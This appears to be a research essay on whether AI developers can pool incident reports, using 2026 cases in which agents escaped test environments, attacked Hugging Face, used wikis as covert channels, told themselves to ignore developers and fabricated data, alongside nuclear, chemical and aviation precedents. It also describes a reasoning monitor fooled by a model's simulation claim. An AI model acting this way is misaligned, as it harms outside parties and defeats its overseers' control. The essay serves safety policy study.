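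Anthropic then asked organizations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow the same practices. Under these practices, testers normally run hacking tests without internet access, confirm that each task is solvable, tell the model what it may not touch, and watch it in real time. OpenAI had published its finding about unsolved tasks five days earlier, but Anthropic might have reached the same conclusion from its own incidents, so it's hard to say how much of this advice came from OpenAI.

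OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. It also told the maker of the shared software about the flaws its agents had exploited. According to Willison, the maker's release notes list eight flaws as found by OpenAI staff. Other customers can now install the fixes, though the Tandem study found that many customers put this off.

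Outsiders have checked little of this work. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover OpenAI's planned corrections or how OpenAI had investigated the incident. METR has signed an agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with wide access to records and staff.

### Did the lessons prevent new incidents?

Another incident began four days after OpenAI's disclosure. From July 25 to 28, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, ran hacking tests in which agents took unauthorized actions on the live internet. It found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so a warning about agents escaping from sealed environments wouldn't have applied directly. Clearer instructions about what they could do online might have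 helped. The institute's security monitoring detected the activity on July 28, and staff contained it within about an hour.

By October, smaller organizations had had more than two months to learn from the July incidents. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October involving Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator. During an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended, agents probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated staff. They accessed no private data.

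Either the earlier lessons had not fully reached Trajectory Labs, or its precautions weren't good enough. This may be because developers had described the lesson too narrowly. Anthropic's new practices apply in full to hacking tests, so an evaluator running an alignment test could easily think they didn't concern it. But agents can misbehave online in many other kinds of work, and OpenAI's agents had already done so during tasks that involved web searches.

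The best evidence of prevention comes from simulations. When Anthropic recreated part of its malicious-code incident, Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training probably explain much of the improvement, but it is cautious about applying the results to the real world. Even if the results do apply, they don't show that the improvement came from another developer's lessons.

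Anthropic used OpenAI's published details to build new tests for its own models, and thanked OpenAI for sharing them. OpenAI could also learn from Anthropic. Some of Anthropic's monitors read a model's reasoning to look for dangerous plans, but they would have missed the malicious-code incident because they accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. OpenAI relies heavily on monitors that read its models' reasoning, so it has good reason to check whether they have the same weakness.

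### What have other developers disclosed?

No other developer appears to have published a count from a search of its past tests, as Anthropic did. Meta confirmed its incident on August 5, after a news report, and blamed the error at Irregular. According to EDRM (2026), an organization for specialists in electronic evidence, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI also went beyond the limits of a hacking test because the list of permitted internet connections was too broad. An overly broad list is a third way for an agent to get online, besides a software flaw and a connection left open by mistake.

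For xAI and some Chinese developers, the evidence comes from outsiders. The AI research group Transluce reported in its series *Incident Investigations* that xAI's Grok and the Chinese models MiniMax and GLM tried to get around website restrictions during public benchmark tests. Transluce did not establish that any attempt succeeded. The developers may not have run these tests themselves, since anyone can run a public benchmark.

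Outsiders also uncovered incidents that OpenAI hadn't announced. In early September, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had used public wikis as message boards. OpenAI had kept quiet about this for weeks, according to Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026). After the news broke, the company acknowledged that such incidents required more transparency (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

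On September 16 OpenAI published six further cases it had observed over the previous six months, along with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. In one, an unreleased model wrote notes to itself that included instructions to ignore messages from developers. Another model searched for leaked access keys, and made up financial data when it couldn't find what it needed. Two cases involved agents exchanging information through channels they weren't supposed to use, much as agents had before the Hugging Face attack.

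*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's new timetable for disclosing incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected case for review. OpenAI will publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which generally involve other organizations, will take longer, though OpenAI may issue an initial notice first. The Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, so the fixed deadlines don't cover the kind of incident that other developers most need to know about.

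The new process could still help by publicizing near misses. If OpenAI had published within 12 business days what its team saw in late May, Anthropic could have started its search in mid-June, about five weeks earlier than it did.

### Why the number of known incidents keeps rising

Each disclosure gave others a reason to search for more incidents. After the reports about wikis, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated its own sites and found OpenAI's agents there too. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of agents using a web security service to get around restrictions as early as March 6, two months before the earliest incidents others had reported at OpenAI. It also reports three attempts to hack public data providers. These discoveries lengthen the list of incidents but don't show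 that agents have become more dangerous.

Searching more records doesn't always turn up additional serious incidents. After finding the January case, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many as in July, and found none as severe. In October, though, it disclosed that its agents had been active on other organizations' websites. According to a New York Times report that Willison quotes, the agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department.

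A fall in incidents after July would also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some tests and training, which could reduce incidents by itself. To tell whether the tests had become safer, researchers would need to know how many runs took place before and after July, and how many of those gave agents a chance to get online.

The available rates aren't comparable. Anthropic's July search found break-ins in about 1 in 23,500 runs, and the British institute found unauthorized actions in about 1 in 12. The institute deliberately gave its agents internet access and counted failed attempts, while Anthropic's figure includes only successful break-ins and leaves out the January case. If every developer that used Irregular published its number of runs and used the same definition of an incident, researchers could start to compare the rates before and after the correction.

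## Would competitors report candidly, and would newcomers join?

Most AI developers have a reason to keep quiet about their incidents. A developer that reports one bears the legal, commercial and reputational harm itself, while its competitors get most of the benefit. American nuclear operators faced a similar problem and largely solved it, with the help of shared liability, a common insurer and a regulator that can shut plants down. AI developers have nothing comparable yet, and even the nuclear industry is struggling to bring newcomers into its incident-sharing system.

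### Who pays for a report and who benefits

Suppose a fault lets an agent escape a developer's test, but the agent does no harm and nobody outside the company notices. Every competitor has the same fault, which has a 1% chance of causing an accident that would cost that competitor $1 billion. A report would save each competitor an expected $10 million, but it would cost the reporter $5 million in legal fees, lost customers and embarrassment. The reporter can fix its own fault without telling anyone.

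If every developer has one incident like this each year, and each incident reveals a different fault, a developer's annual gain or loss from sharing is as follows.

| What happens | With 5 developers | With 20 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports | +$35 million | +$185 million |
| Everyone reports except this developer | +$40 million | +$190 million |
| Nobody reports | 0 | 0 |
| Only this developer reports | −$5 million | −$5 million |

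Developers are all much better off if they all report, but each one saves $5 million by staying silent, whatever the others do. Growth from 5 developers to 20 makes each report far more valuable to the industry without making it more valuable to the company that files it.

Other developers could threaten to exclude any developer that hides incidents. Losing a year of shared lessons would cost a developer $35 million in the smaller industry and $185 million in the larger one, so the threat would work even if the others discovered only a minority of the hidden incidents. They would still have to discover some, and that could be difficult because even the victims may not notice an incident, as Anthropic found, and a developer that reports no incidents may have had none.

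### When sharing replaces a developer's own safety spending

Even if developers do share, they may respond by spending less on safety themselves. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled this for two firms that want to prevent hackers from breaking in. Each firm chooses its own security spending, x, to minimize its total expected cost:

P(x, y) × L + x

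Here L is what a break-in would cost the firm, P is the chance of one, and y is the part of the other firm's spending that benefits this firm through sharing. P falls as the firm's own spending or y rises, and the result depends on how the two combine. The rows below use different formulas for P, so the amounts are comparable only within a row.

| Effect of the other firm's lessons | Own spending, without and with sharing | Chance of a break-in, without and with sharing |
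|---|---|---|
| They replace the firm's own spending dollar for dollar | 10 → 6.7 | No change |
| They cut the risk by three quarters | 9 → 4 | 10% → 5% |
| They cut the risk by half | 1.70 → 1.56 | 0.185% → 0.194% |

In the top row, each firm shares half of what it learns and uses the lessons only to save money. In the middle row, the firm's spending cut doubles the risk, which undoes part of the benefit. In the bottom row, a small spending cut slightly more than doubles the risk, so the firm ends up less secure than before. It is still better off, because it saves more money than it expects to lose.

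That would be a bad trade-off for the public if the accident also harmed other people, because L includes only the firm's own losses. It also means that each developer's accident rate could fall much less than the value of the shared lessons suggests, or not at all.

The model assumes that firms already know how much risk they face. Anthropic apparently didn't know until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search its own records. An incident elsewhere can lead a company to spend more if the news reveals that the company had underestimated the danger. That effect may fade once everyone knows about the danger.

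When Gordon and colleagues let the firms decide how much to share, the only stable outcome was no sharing, even though reporting did them no legal or reputational harm. In the dollar-for-dollar example, each firm spends 6.7 when both share. If one stops sharing, the other has to spend 10 again. Half of that still benefits the firm that stopped, which now needs to spend only 5. In a 2002 survey they cite, about 48% of respondents said their companies told nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said they told one of the industry sharing centres that the US government had encouraged.

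Customers' reactions could change this result. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two competing firms whose customers trust them more, and buy more, when the firms cooperate on security. In the main version of the model, if one firm shares more information or spends more on security, the other does more of both. But if cooperation puts customers off, neither firm shares anything. Sharing also becomes less attractive if it lowers a competitor's cost of serving each customer, because the competitor can then cut its prices.

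So sharing is more likely to add to AI developers' own safety work if their customers reward it. Large businesses that buy AI agents might reward it, since an escaped agent could damage their systems, but someone choosing a chatbot probably won't know which developers share incidents.

### Why nuclear operators cooperated

Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each firm for the other's losses and paying it a fixed subsidy, set so that well-behaved firms break even on average. Each firm would then have a reason to help prevent break-ins at the other. American nuclear operators have had a similar arrangement since before Three Mile Island.

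Under the Price-Anderson Act, a plant's own insurance pays first for damage that an accident does to the public. If that isn't enough, the owners of all the country's reactors have to contribute, whoever caused the accident. According to NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, in about 2001 the insurance covered $200 million, after which owners could owe $10 million a year for each reactor for about seven and a half years. The amounts have risen since. Operators have never had to make these contributions, because insurance covered the claims after Three Mile Island.

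Devanney argues that operators set up INPO because Three Mile Island made them realize they were insuring each other. The liability, about $75 million per reactor, was probably only part of the reason, since a utility would lose far more if public anger closed its plants. Rees focuses on this broader threat in *Hostages of Each Other*, a 1994 book that draws on well over a hundred interviews. He argues that an accident at one plant endangers every operator, so each has a stake in how the others run their plants. INPO's founders told the NRC that the need to help each other focus on safety became clear to many of them in April and May 1979, within weeks of the accident.

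Insurance gives operators another reason to cooperate. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a member-owned insurer, covers essentially all the property of US nuclear utilities, according to Captive International (2019). After large losses it can charge each member up to ten times its annual premium, though as of 2019 it had never done so. Members therefore also pay for each other's accidents through their insurance, and the insurer sees INPO's evaluations. Devanney thinks a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance, which would make membership effectively mandatory.

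Chief executives also put pressure on each other. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes a mandatory meeting on INPO's plant evaluations, where chief executives whose plants performed poorly must tell the others what went wrong and how they will fix it. The utility executive Michael Morris said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors, but knew less about two of its coal units.

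### Do AI developers have the same reasons?

An AI developer can gain from a competitor's accident, because a company that stops trusting OpenAI's agents can switch to Anthropic's. In 1979 most American utilities had a monopoly in their own area, so they couldn't take customers from a neighbour whose reactor had failed. Gordon and colleagues left gains from a competitor's accident out of their model, but noted that such gains would give firms another reason not to share.

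If one AI developer caused a catastrophe, governments might respond by restricting all of them. Developers therefore have the strongest reason to share lessons that could prevent a catastrophe, and a much weaker reason to share those that would only spare a competitor some embarrassment. But it is hard to tell in advance which lessons could prevent a catastrophe. For example, an incident in which an agent tries a few passwords and then gives up could be a precursor of something much worse.

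AI developers have no shared liability like that under the Price-Anderson Act. Suppose the developers in the earlier example split the $1 billion cost of any accident equally. A report that removed a 1% risk at each competitor would then save the reporter an expected $8 million with 5 developers and $9.5 million with 20. Both amounts exceed the $5 million cost of reporting, so developers would still have an incentive to report as the industry grew. But a developer that caused an accident would pay only a fifth or a twentieth of the damage. Nuclear operators limit this problem by inspecting each other, and AI developers would have to do something similar.

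An insurer could require developers to share incidents, as nuclear insurers in effect require INPO membership. But AI developers have no mutual insurer that covers nearly all of them, and the biggest could pay for many accidents themselves. It's also unclear what an insurer would cover. *NVIDIA's Open Security AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Kevin Kirkwood, security chief at Exabeam, as saying the industry still needs agreed rules on who is liable when an agent exceeds its scope.

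Peer pressure among chief executives would be easier to copy, at least while there are only a few leading developers. Six chief executives could meet several times a year and question whoever's company had the worst incident. But AI developers compete much harder than utilities did, and each would be revealing its weaknesses to its rivals.

### What happened in the chemical industry

A shared threat isn't enough by itself. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Five years later the main American trade association started a programme called Responsible Care and required every member to join. The programme set out more than 100 management practices covering accidents, pollution and worker safety. But members set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and the association did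 not expel anyone for failing to comply.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members of the programme improved faster than other chemical companies. They used reports of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and type of production. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

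Members improved no faster than non-members, and more slowly in some of the models. Firms that polluted more than others of their type were also more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that some firms used membership to look responsible without doing much more. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so members' totals alone could have made the programme look successful.

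The study measured emissions, not accidents, and its models explained little of the variation between firms. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. But unlike the evidence on INPO, the study includes a large group of similar firms that didn't take part.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with INPO, which had fewer members that competed less with each other. INPO also had what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", the NRC. INPO has twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered the plant to shut down.

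By 2002 the chemical industry had replaced the codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later argued, in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, and often on third parties who check compliance.

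The Frontier Model Forum's agreement currently looks more like early Responsible Care than INPO, because it is voluntary and the Forum has announced no inspections or penalties. Unlike Responsible Care, the Forum doesn't seem to give members a public badge of safety for sharing, so a careless developer has less to gain by joining for appearances.

### Why most reactor start-ups have not joined INPO

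A larger group would have more lessons to share, but its members would find it harder to notice who was withholding information. Gal-Or and Ghose find that firms gain less from sharing and security spending as the number of firms grows, and that larger firms gain more than small ones. Both results are discouraging for an industry that grows by adding small developers. A more hopeful result is that an established firm that commits to sharing before a newcomer arrives can lead the newcomer to share more too.

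The American nuclear industry is now testing whether newcomers will join. Dozens of companies want to build new kinds of reactor, and most have never built a reactor. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported in April that only one of the nine companies in a US Department of Energy pilot programme, Natura Resources, had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, which is a looser commitment than the full membership utilities have.

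Camacho asked all nine about their plans. Oklo hoped to join the supplier programme as early as this year. Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission and Last Energy said they might join an INPO programme. Radiant Industries and Terrestrial Energy replied without saying whether they would join, and Antares Nuclear and Valar Atomics did not reply.

Aalo's adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said it was too early to commit because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors. He also questioned how well a system designed for large plants would suit small ones, but said Aalo would use INPO's best practices in the meantime. Scott Morris, a consultant who used to work at the NRC, told Camacho that start-ups question anything that doesn't directly make them money, and that they haven't yet seen how INPO can make a plant more reliable.

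Competition is another obstacle. INPO executive Jeff Place told Gallier that new developers want to protect their designs, so INPO has been drawing up non-disclosure agreements before it talks to some of them.

Place's main reply is that an accident at any reactor, including a newcomer's, would hurt the whole industry. He also says safety saves money, because recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. INPO has set up a committee where newcomers can say what they need and influence how it works. By April its supplier programme included 11 reactor vendors, and it had signed non-disclosure agreements with seven more companies and begun talks with another five. Place said these were most of the leading companies in the new market, and that the few INPO hadn't spoken to included some of the companies in the pilot.

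The figure of one in nine may therefore overstate the problem. Many start-ups have only designs so far, and INPO can still recruit them before they run a plant. Those that apply for the usual NRC licences will have to meet federal training rules, which existing operators do through INPO's accreditation system. Insurers also consider INPO's practices when deciding whether to cover a reactor and at what price.

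But the companies in the pilot can start by getting authorization from the Department of Energy instead, and the programme was aiming for working reactors by July 4, 2026. The NRC also argues for inspecting plants less because the industry has a strong safety culture, but that argument doesn't apply to companies that have yet to join INPO.

### AI developers outside the Forum

AI newcomers have even less reason to join a sharing scheme, because they don't need a reactor licence or nuclear insurance, and many already run capable models. The large companies haven't agreed on a single scheme either. Muncaster noted that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were missing from the Open Secure AI Alliance at its launch in July. Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the Forum. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, joined the alliance but is not a Forum member.

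None of the Forum's six members is Chinese. American developers would probably hesitate to give Chinese companies details of their hacking tests, especially when they suspect some of those companies of copying their models. A Chinese developer might worry about how the American government would use its reports.

Nuclear operators have cooperated despite this kind of rivalry. According to Gallier, INPO staff and their colleagues at WANO's Atlanta centre visit China's new gas-cooled reactor at Shidao Bay several times a year, and WANO is setting up a regional centre in Shanghai. An AI exchange could start with lessons that reveal little about how to build a better model, such as how to check that a test environment has no internet connection.

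Some Chinese developers already publish incidents, though other companies may not notice. A reader's comment on CircleID's article describes an escape by an Alibaba agent called ROME. The team first suspected an ordinary security breach, and found the real cause by comparing firewall and training records. The team mentioned the episode briefly in a long technical paper, and the press missed it for months.

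Developers of open-weight models may never hear about an incident because someone else is running the model. Gene Moody of the security firm Action1 told Muncaster that thousands of such models exist, and that many can run with no connection to the company that made them. The developer can release a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. To learn of these incidents, an exchange would need reports from the businesses, cloud companies and researchers who use the models.

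Publishing lessons would help all these outsiders, but it would weaken their reason to join, because they could read the lessons without contributing their own.

### Can the law punish negligence without discouraging disclosure?

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times). The state says the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state is right, a penalty would give every developer a reason to be more careful, including those outside any sharing scheme.

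But the case may also lead developers to say less. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its teams saw warning signs more than a month before the attack. Other developers badly needed to know this, but the disclosure could also help California argue that the attack was foreseeable.

OpenAI would have had trouble hiding its role for long, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack. A developer is more tempted to stay silent when nobody else has noticed the incident. Suppose an incident carries a $100 million penalty and has a 25% chance of coming out if the developer says nothing. The expected cost of silence is then $25 million, compared with $100 million for disclosure. A larger penalty widens that gap, so it makes the developer more secretive as well as more careful.

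A safe harbour for reported incidents could help. Suppose the law cut the penalty to $20 million for developers that report promptly. For an incident that might otherwise stay hidden, reporting would then cost less than the $25 million expected penalty for staying silent, and developers would still have nearly as much reason to be careful. For an accident that everyone is certain to hear about, the same discount would cut the expected penalty from $100 million to $20 million, and the report would reveal much less. This is a good argument for protecting reports of near misses but not of serious accidents, a distinction the FAA makes for pilots.

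The discount works only if developers think they might otherwise get caught. If the chance of discovery were 5%, the expected penalty for silence would be just $5 million, so even a $20 million penalty for reporting would be too high to encourage it. The commenter on CircleID's article argues that air traffic controllers can often see a pilot's mistake without a report, but nobody can see inside an AI company in the same way. The commenter also doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the incidents of 2026. Lawmakers might accept a narrower deal in which developers have to keep complete records and let inspectors see them, hiding an incident carries a much larger penalty than reporting it, and victims can still claim compensation.

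### Competition law, neutral recipients and compulsory membership

Laws against collusion also limit how competitors can cooperate. The Frontier Model Forum had to design its exchange to comply with them, and it says that unclear rules about what companies may share can undermine the effort. King and Lenox note that these laws often restrict an industry's power to punish its own members, a power Responsible Care lacked.

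A narrow antitrust exemption would help. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from antitrust claims when they exchanged information about cyber threats, though it did not allow them to fix prices. A similar law for AI could protect developers that share information about their own accidents, and let an industry body penalize members that hide them. But competitors could also use their meetings to coordinate prices. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms that coordinate their security work become safer, but if they also coordinate prices, customers pay more and buy less. Established developers might also set safety rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Letting an outsider attend the meetings and publishing the rules would reduce both risks.

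With a neutral recipient like NASA, developers wouldn't have to send their reports directly to competitors. SAFE, the alliance's proposed exchange, has no such recipient, since governments could take part only as observers. CircleID's article proposes keeping reports confidential and publishing the lessons by default. The company involved could correct errors but wouldn't have the final say on whether publication was safe.

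Even a neutral body can lose companies' trust. CERT, a US government-sponsored centre, collected reports of software flaws. In January 2003 a security company, NGSS, accused CERT of passing NGSS's findings to third parties, including potential competitors. Gal-Or and Ghose report that NGSS ended the relationship. A leak from an AI incident exchange could be worse, because it might show attackers how to get an agent out of a test environment.

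Compulsory membership is the most direct way to bring in newcomers, who may be the most likely to have accidents and the least likely to join voluntarily. But it could be expensive. INPO's budget works out at about $5 million a year per member, which a large developer could easily afford but a start-up might struggle to pay. Revenue-based fees and simpler rules for small developers would help, provided that those with dangerous models still had to report near misses. The scheme would also need inspectors, because forcing a company to join wouldn't make it candid.

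No single country could make every developer join. But most developers need computing power, customers and outside testers, and some of these come from companies that work across borders. If cloud providers or large customers dealt only with developers that shared their incidents, they could serve the same role as insurers do for INPO. They would have to agree to turn away business, though, and a cloud provider that didn't join them could take the customers they refused.

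## Can pooled lessons prevent a catastrophe that has not happened before?

Pooled lessons can prevent an unprecedented catastrophe only if its cause first shows up in a less serious incident. In the earlier fault model, the industry learns from its first accident, which doesn't help if nobody can recover from that accident. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) covers cases in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Where it is impossible, the lessons have to come from near misses and lesser accidents, and developers have to act on them in time.

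### Will a warning come before the accident?

Suppose every developer has the same fault. At each of them it causes catastrophic accidents at a rate of λ a year, and it causes m near misses for every such accident. Developers notice and report a share r of the near misses, so each developer sends out reports at a rate of rmλ a year. If everyone corrects the fault as soon as the first report arrives, an accident can happen only if it comes before that report. With n developers, the chance of this is

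nλ/(nλ + nrmλ) = 1/(1 + rm)

The number of developers cancels out, because each one adds accidents and warnings in the same proportion. With m = 30 and r = 0.3, the chance is 10% whether there are 5 developers or 20. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) gives a similar result for a single AI agent, which can finish its task, stop, or overstep its limits. If the probability of each outcome is the same at every attempt, the chance that the agent eventually oversteps its limits is the probability of overstepping divided by the sum of all three probabilities.

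If correcting the fault everywhere takes d years, the chance of an accident becomes

1/(1 + rm) + [rm/(1 + rm)](1 − e^(−nλd))

The added term covers cases where the report comes first but an accident happens before everyone has fixed the fault. The number of developers now matters because, with more developers, more systems run with the fault during the delay. The table uses λ = 0.05 and a delay of three months (d = 0.25). All of these numbers are illustrative, not estimates of the risk from AI.

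| Chance that the fault causes a catastrophe | 5 developers | 20 developers |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer learns only from its own near misses, and corrects the fault at once | 41% | 88% |
| Developers share near misses, and correct the fault after three months | 15% | 30% |
| Developers share near misses, and correct the fault at once | 10% | 10% |

Sharing helps a great deal here, but 20 developers would have to cut the delay to about three weeks to be as safe as five developers with a three-month delay. One of the agent incidents in Bouke's study became public 98 days after it happened, so more than three months had passed before other developers could start acting on it.

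The 10% in the bottom row is also less reassuring than it looks, because it applies to a single fault. With ten such faults, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 65%. The 10% also covers the whole life of the fault, so it doesn't show that a larger industry runs into rare faults sooner. If λ were only 0.001, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years would be 3.9% with 5 developers and 8.6% with 20.

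A value of 0.3 for r is plausible where people are used to reporting. Around Washington National airport, they reported about a quarter as many close calls as a tracking system recorded within 500 feet. Reporting may be much rarer in other workplaces. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, most of the nurses interviewed said they never reported near misses to their unit. Some warned colleagues through a messaging app, which left no record others could easily consult later. If r fell to 0.05 in the example, the chance of an accident coming first would rise from 10% to 40%. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties points out that efforts to catalogue AI incidents rely on media reports, and that journalists rarely hear about near misses.

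Even a good reporting system can detect a hazard and still fail to prevent accidents. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes how analysts at NASA's aviation reporting system noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even while following at the prescribed distance. The reports didn't reach the right officials at the FAA, which acted only after several accidents.

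### Do minor and major accidents share causes?

A near miss counts towards m only if it has the same cause as the accident. Herbert Heinrich studied about 50,000 workplace incidents and concluded in the 1930s that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 incidents with no injury. If all 329 lesser events shared the major injury's cause, and people reported 30% of them, the chance of the major injury happening before any reported event would be 1%.

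*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) describes two objections to the triangle. Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because his original data are not available. And the safety specialist Fred Manuele argues that deaths and severe injuries often happen without warning from lesser incidents. Studies have disagreed about whether minor and major incidents have the same causes.

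Yorio and Moore tested part of the theory on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. They adjusted for hours worked, because big mines have more incidents of every kind, and for the other types of incident. After these adjustments, each additional permanently disabling injury at a mine raised the odds of a death there the following year by 37%, and each additional serious event without an injury raised them by 2%. Before the adjustments, each disabling injury multiplied the odds by 6.6, each serious event without an injury raised them by 8%, and less severe injuries also predicted deaths, which they no longer did afterward.

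Events that injure nobody, including some fires, explosions and roof falls, may be the most useful warning. Per hour worked, mines that were about to have a fatal year had nearly seven times as many of these events as other mines, but only about twice as many injuries that kept people off work. Some of that gap may reflect the type of mine, since gravel pits, for example, have no roof to fall in. The study also did not check whether the deaths had the same causes as the earlier events.

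This pattern fits the view of Andrew Hale, a safety researcher at Delft University of Technology. Dunlop's *Beyond the safety triangle* reports that Hale thinks it is wrong to conclude that minor and major incidents have the same causes, and that he recommends concentrating on incidents that could have become disasters. A refinery can prevent slips and falls without making an explosion any less likely. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, former union safety official James Howe says that some companies with award-winning injury rates have had some of the worst catastrophes.

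Airline data are weak evidence for or against Heinrich. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found that major American airlines with more incidents had a slightly lower risk of passenger deaths. The correlation with death risk was −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious nonfatal accidents. But fatal accidents were so rare that the differences in death risk between the largest airlines could have been due to chance. Barnett and Wang object to using the number of incidents as a measure of safety, though they still want safety staff to learn whatever they can from every incident.

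An AI incident exchange could make the same mistake as a refinery that counts slips and falls to judge its risk of an explosion. It might collect thousands of reports of chatbots inventing facts while its members learn nothing about how an agent could cause a catastrophe. A report of an agent that got out of a test environment and did no harm would be more useful. It is more like a report of a roof fall in an empty tunnel, where no one was hurt but the same failure could have killed people.

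### Would an AI catastrophe have precursors?

There are good reasons to expect pooled lessons to give some protection against a catastrophe that has not happened before. Bouke examined 22 published incidents in which agents went beyond their limits, and found that they had much in common. In 13, the agent carried on when it should have stopped, and in 20, its surroundings let it do something it wasn't supposed to do. Bouke treats the risk of such an incident as the chance that an agent tries to overstep its limits, multiplied by the chance that its surroundings let the attempt succeed. A harmless blocked attempt and a disaster can therefore begin with the same behaviour.

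Incidents with weaker models may also serve as warnings while the models are still easy to stop. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* calls such events "warning shots" and argues that the earlier they come, the more time researchers have to understand them. There are many candidates. By late September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected model behaviour, according to an Axios report quoted in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026). If even a small fraction of these episodes have a cause that could lead to a catastrophe, m could be well above 30.

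But a catastrophe might depend on an ability that earlier models lacked. Developers often test for precursor capabilities, which are easier skills that they expect a model to acquire before a dangerous one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) warns that the dangerous ability may follow too soon for developers to act, or could appear without the expected precursor. Wei and Heim note that new abilities can also emerge unexpectedly after a model's release. If half of all catastrophic faults gave no warning and the other half were like the one in the example, the accident would have an average 55% chance of coming first, even with immediate correction.

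Some failures also stay hidden. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that developers' ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. Anthropic, for example, took about seven months to find its January break-in. Incident records will also undercount attempts by agents that conceal what they are doing.

The most worrying possibility is that near misses become rarer without the danger falling. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* expects fewer warning shots as systems get better at strategy, whether or not they also get safer. A model that can tell when it would get caught might behave well in every test and misbehave only when it expects to succeed. If this cut m from 30 to 3, the chance of the accident coming first would rise from 10% to 53%, but developers would see only a reassuring fall in near misses. *International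 Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), which considers when governments could safely relax limits on AI development, treats an absence of incidents as only weak evidence of safety, because systems that cause no harm under the limits might still cause harm without them.

Nobody yet knows how large m is for AI. Bouke also reviewed 102 safety evaluations of agents. Few distinguished attempts that a barrier blocked from attempts that succeeded, and none published everything needed to estimate the risk at each attempt. Developers could fix this with little effort by recording every blocked attempt, which would also give them more near misses to share.

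### Learning from one event, or from none

Even a large exchange may receive only one or two reports that bear on a possible catastrophe. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organizations learn from so little experience. An organization can learn more from a rare event by studying it in great detail and considering several interpretations. It can also imagine events that almost happened, or that might have. Flight Safety Foundation (2022) recommends detailed study to airlines, which now have so few accidents that they would rarely learn if they relied on accidents alone.

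AI developers could learn from the attack on Hugging Face in two ways. Investigators can study each point where somebody might have noticed or stopped the agents, so one attack can yield many lessons. They can also ask what would have happened if the agents had pursued a more dangerous goal than finding out how the test was scored.

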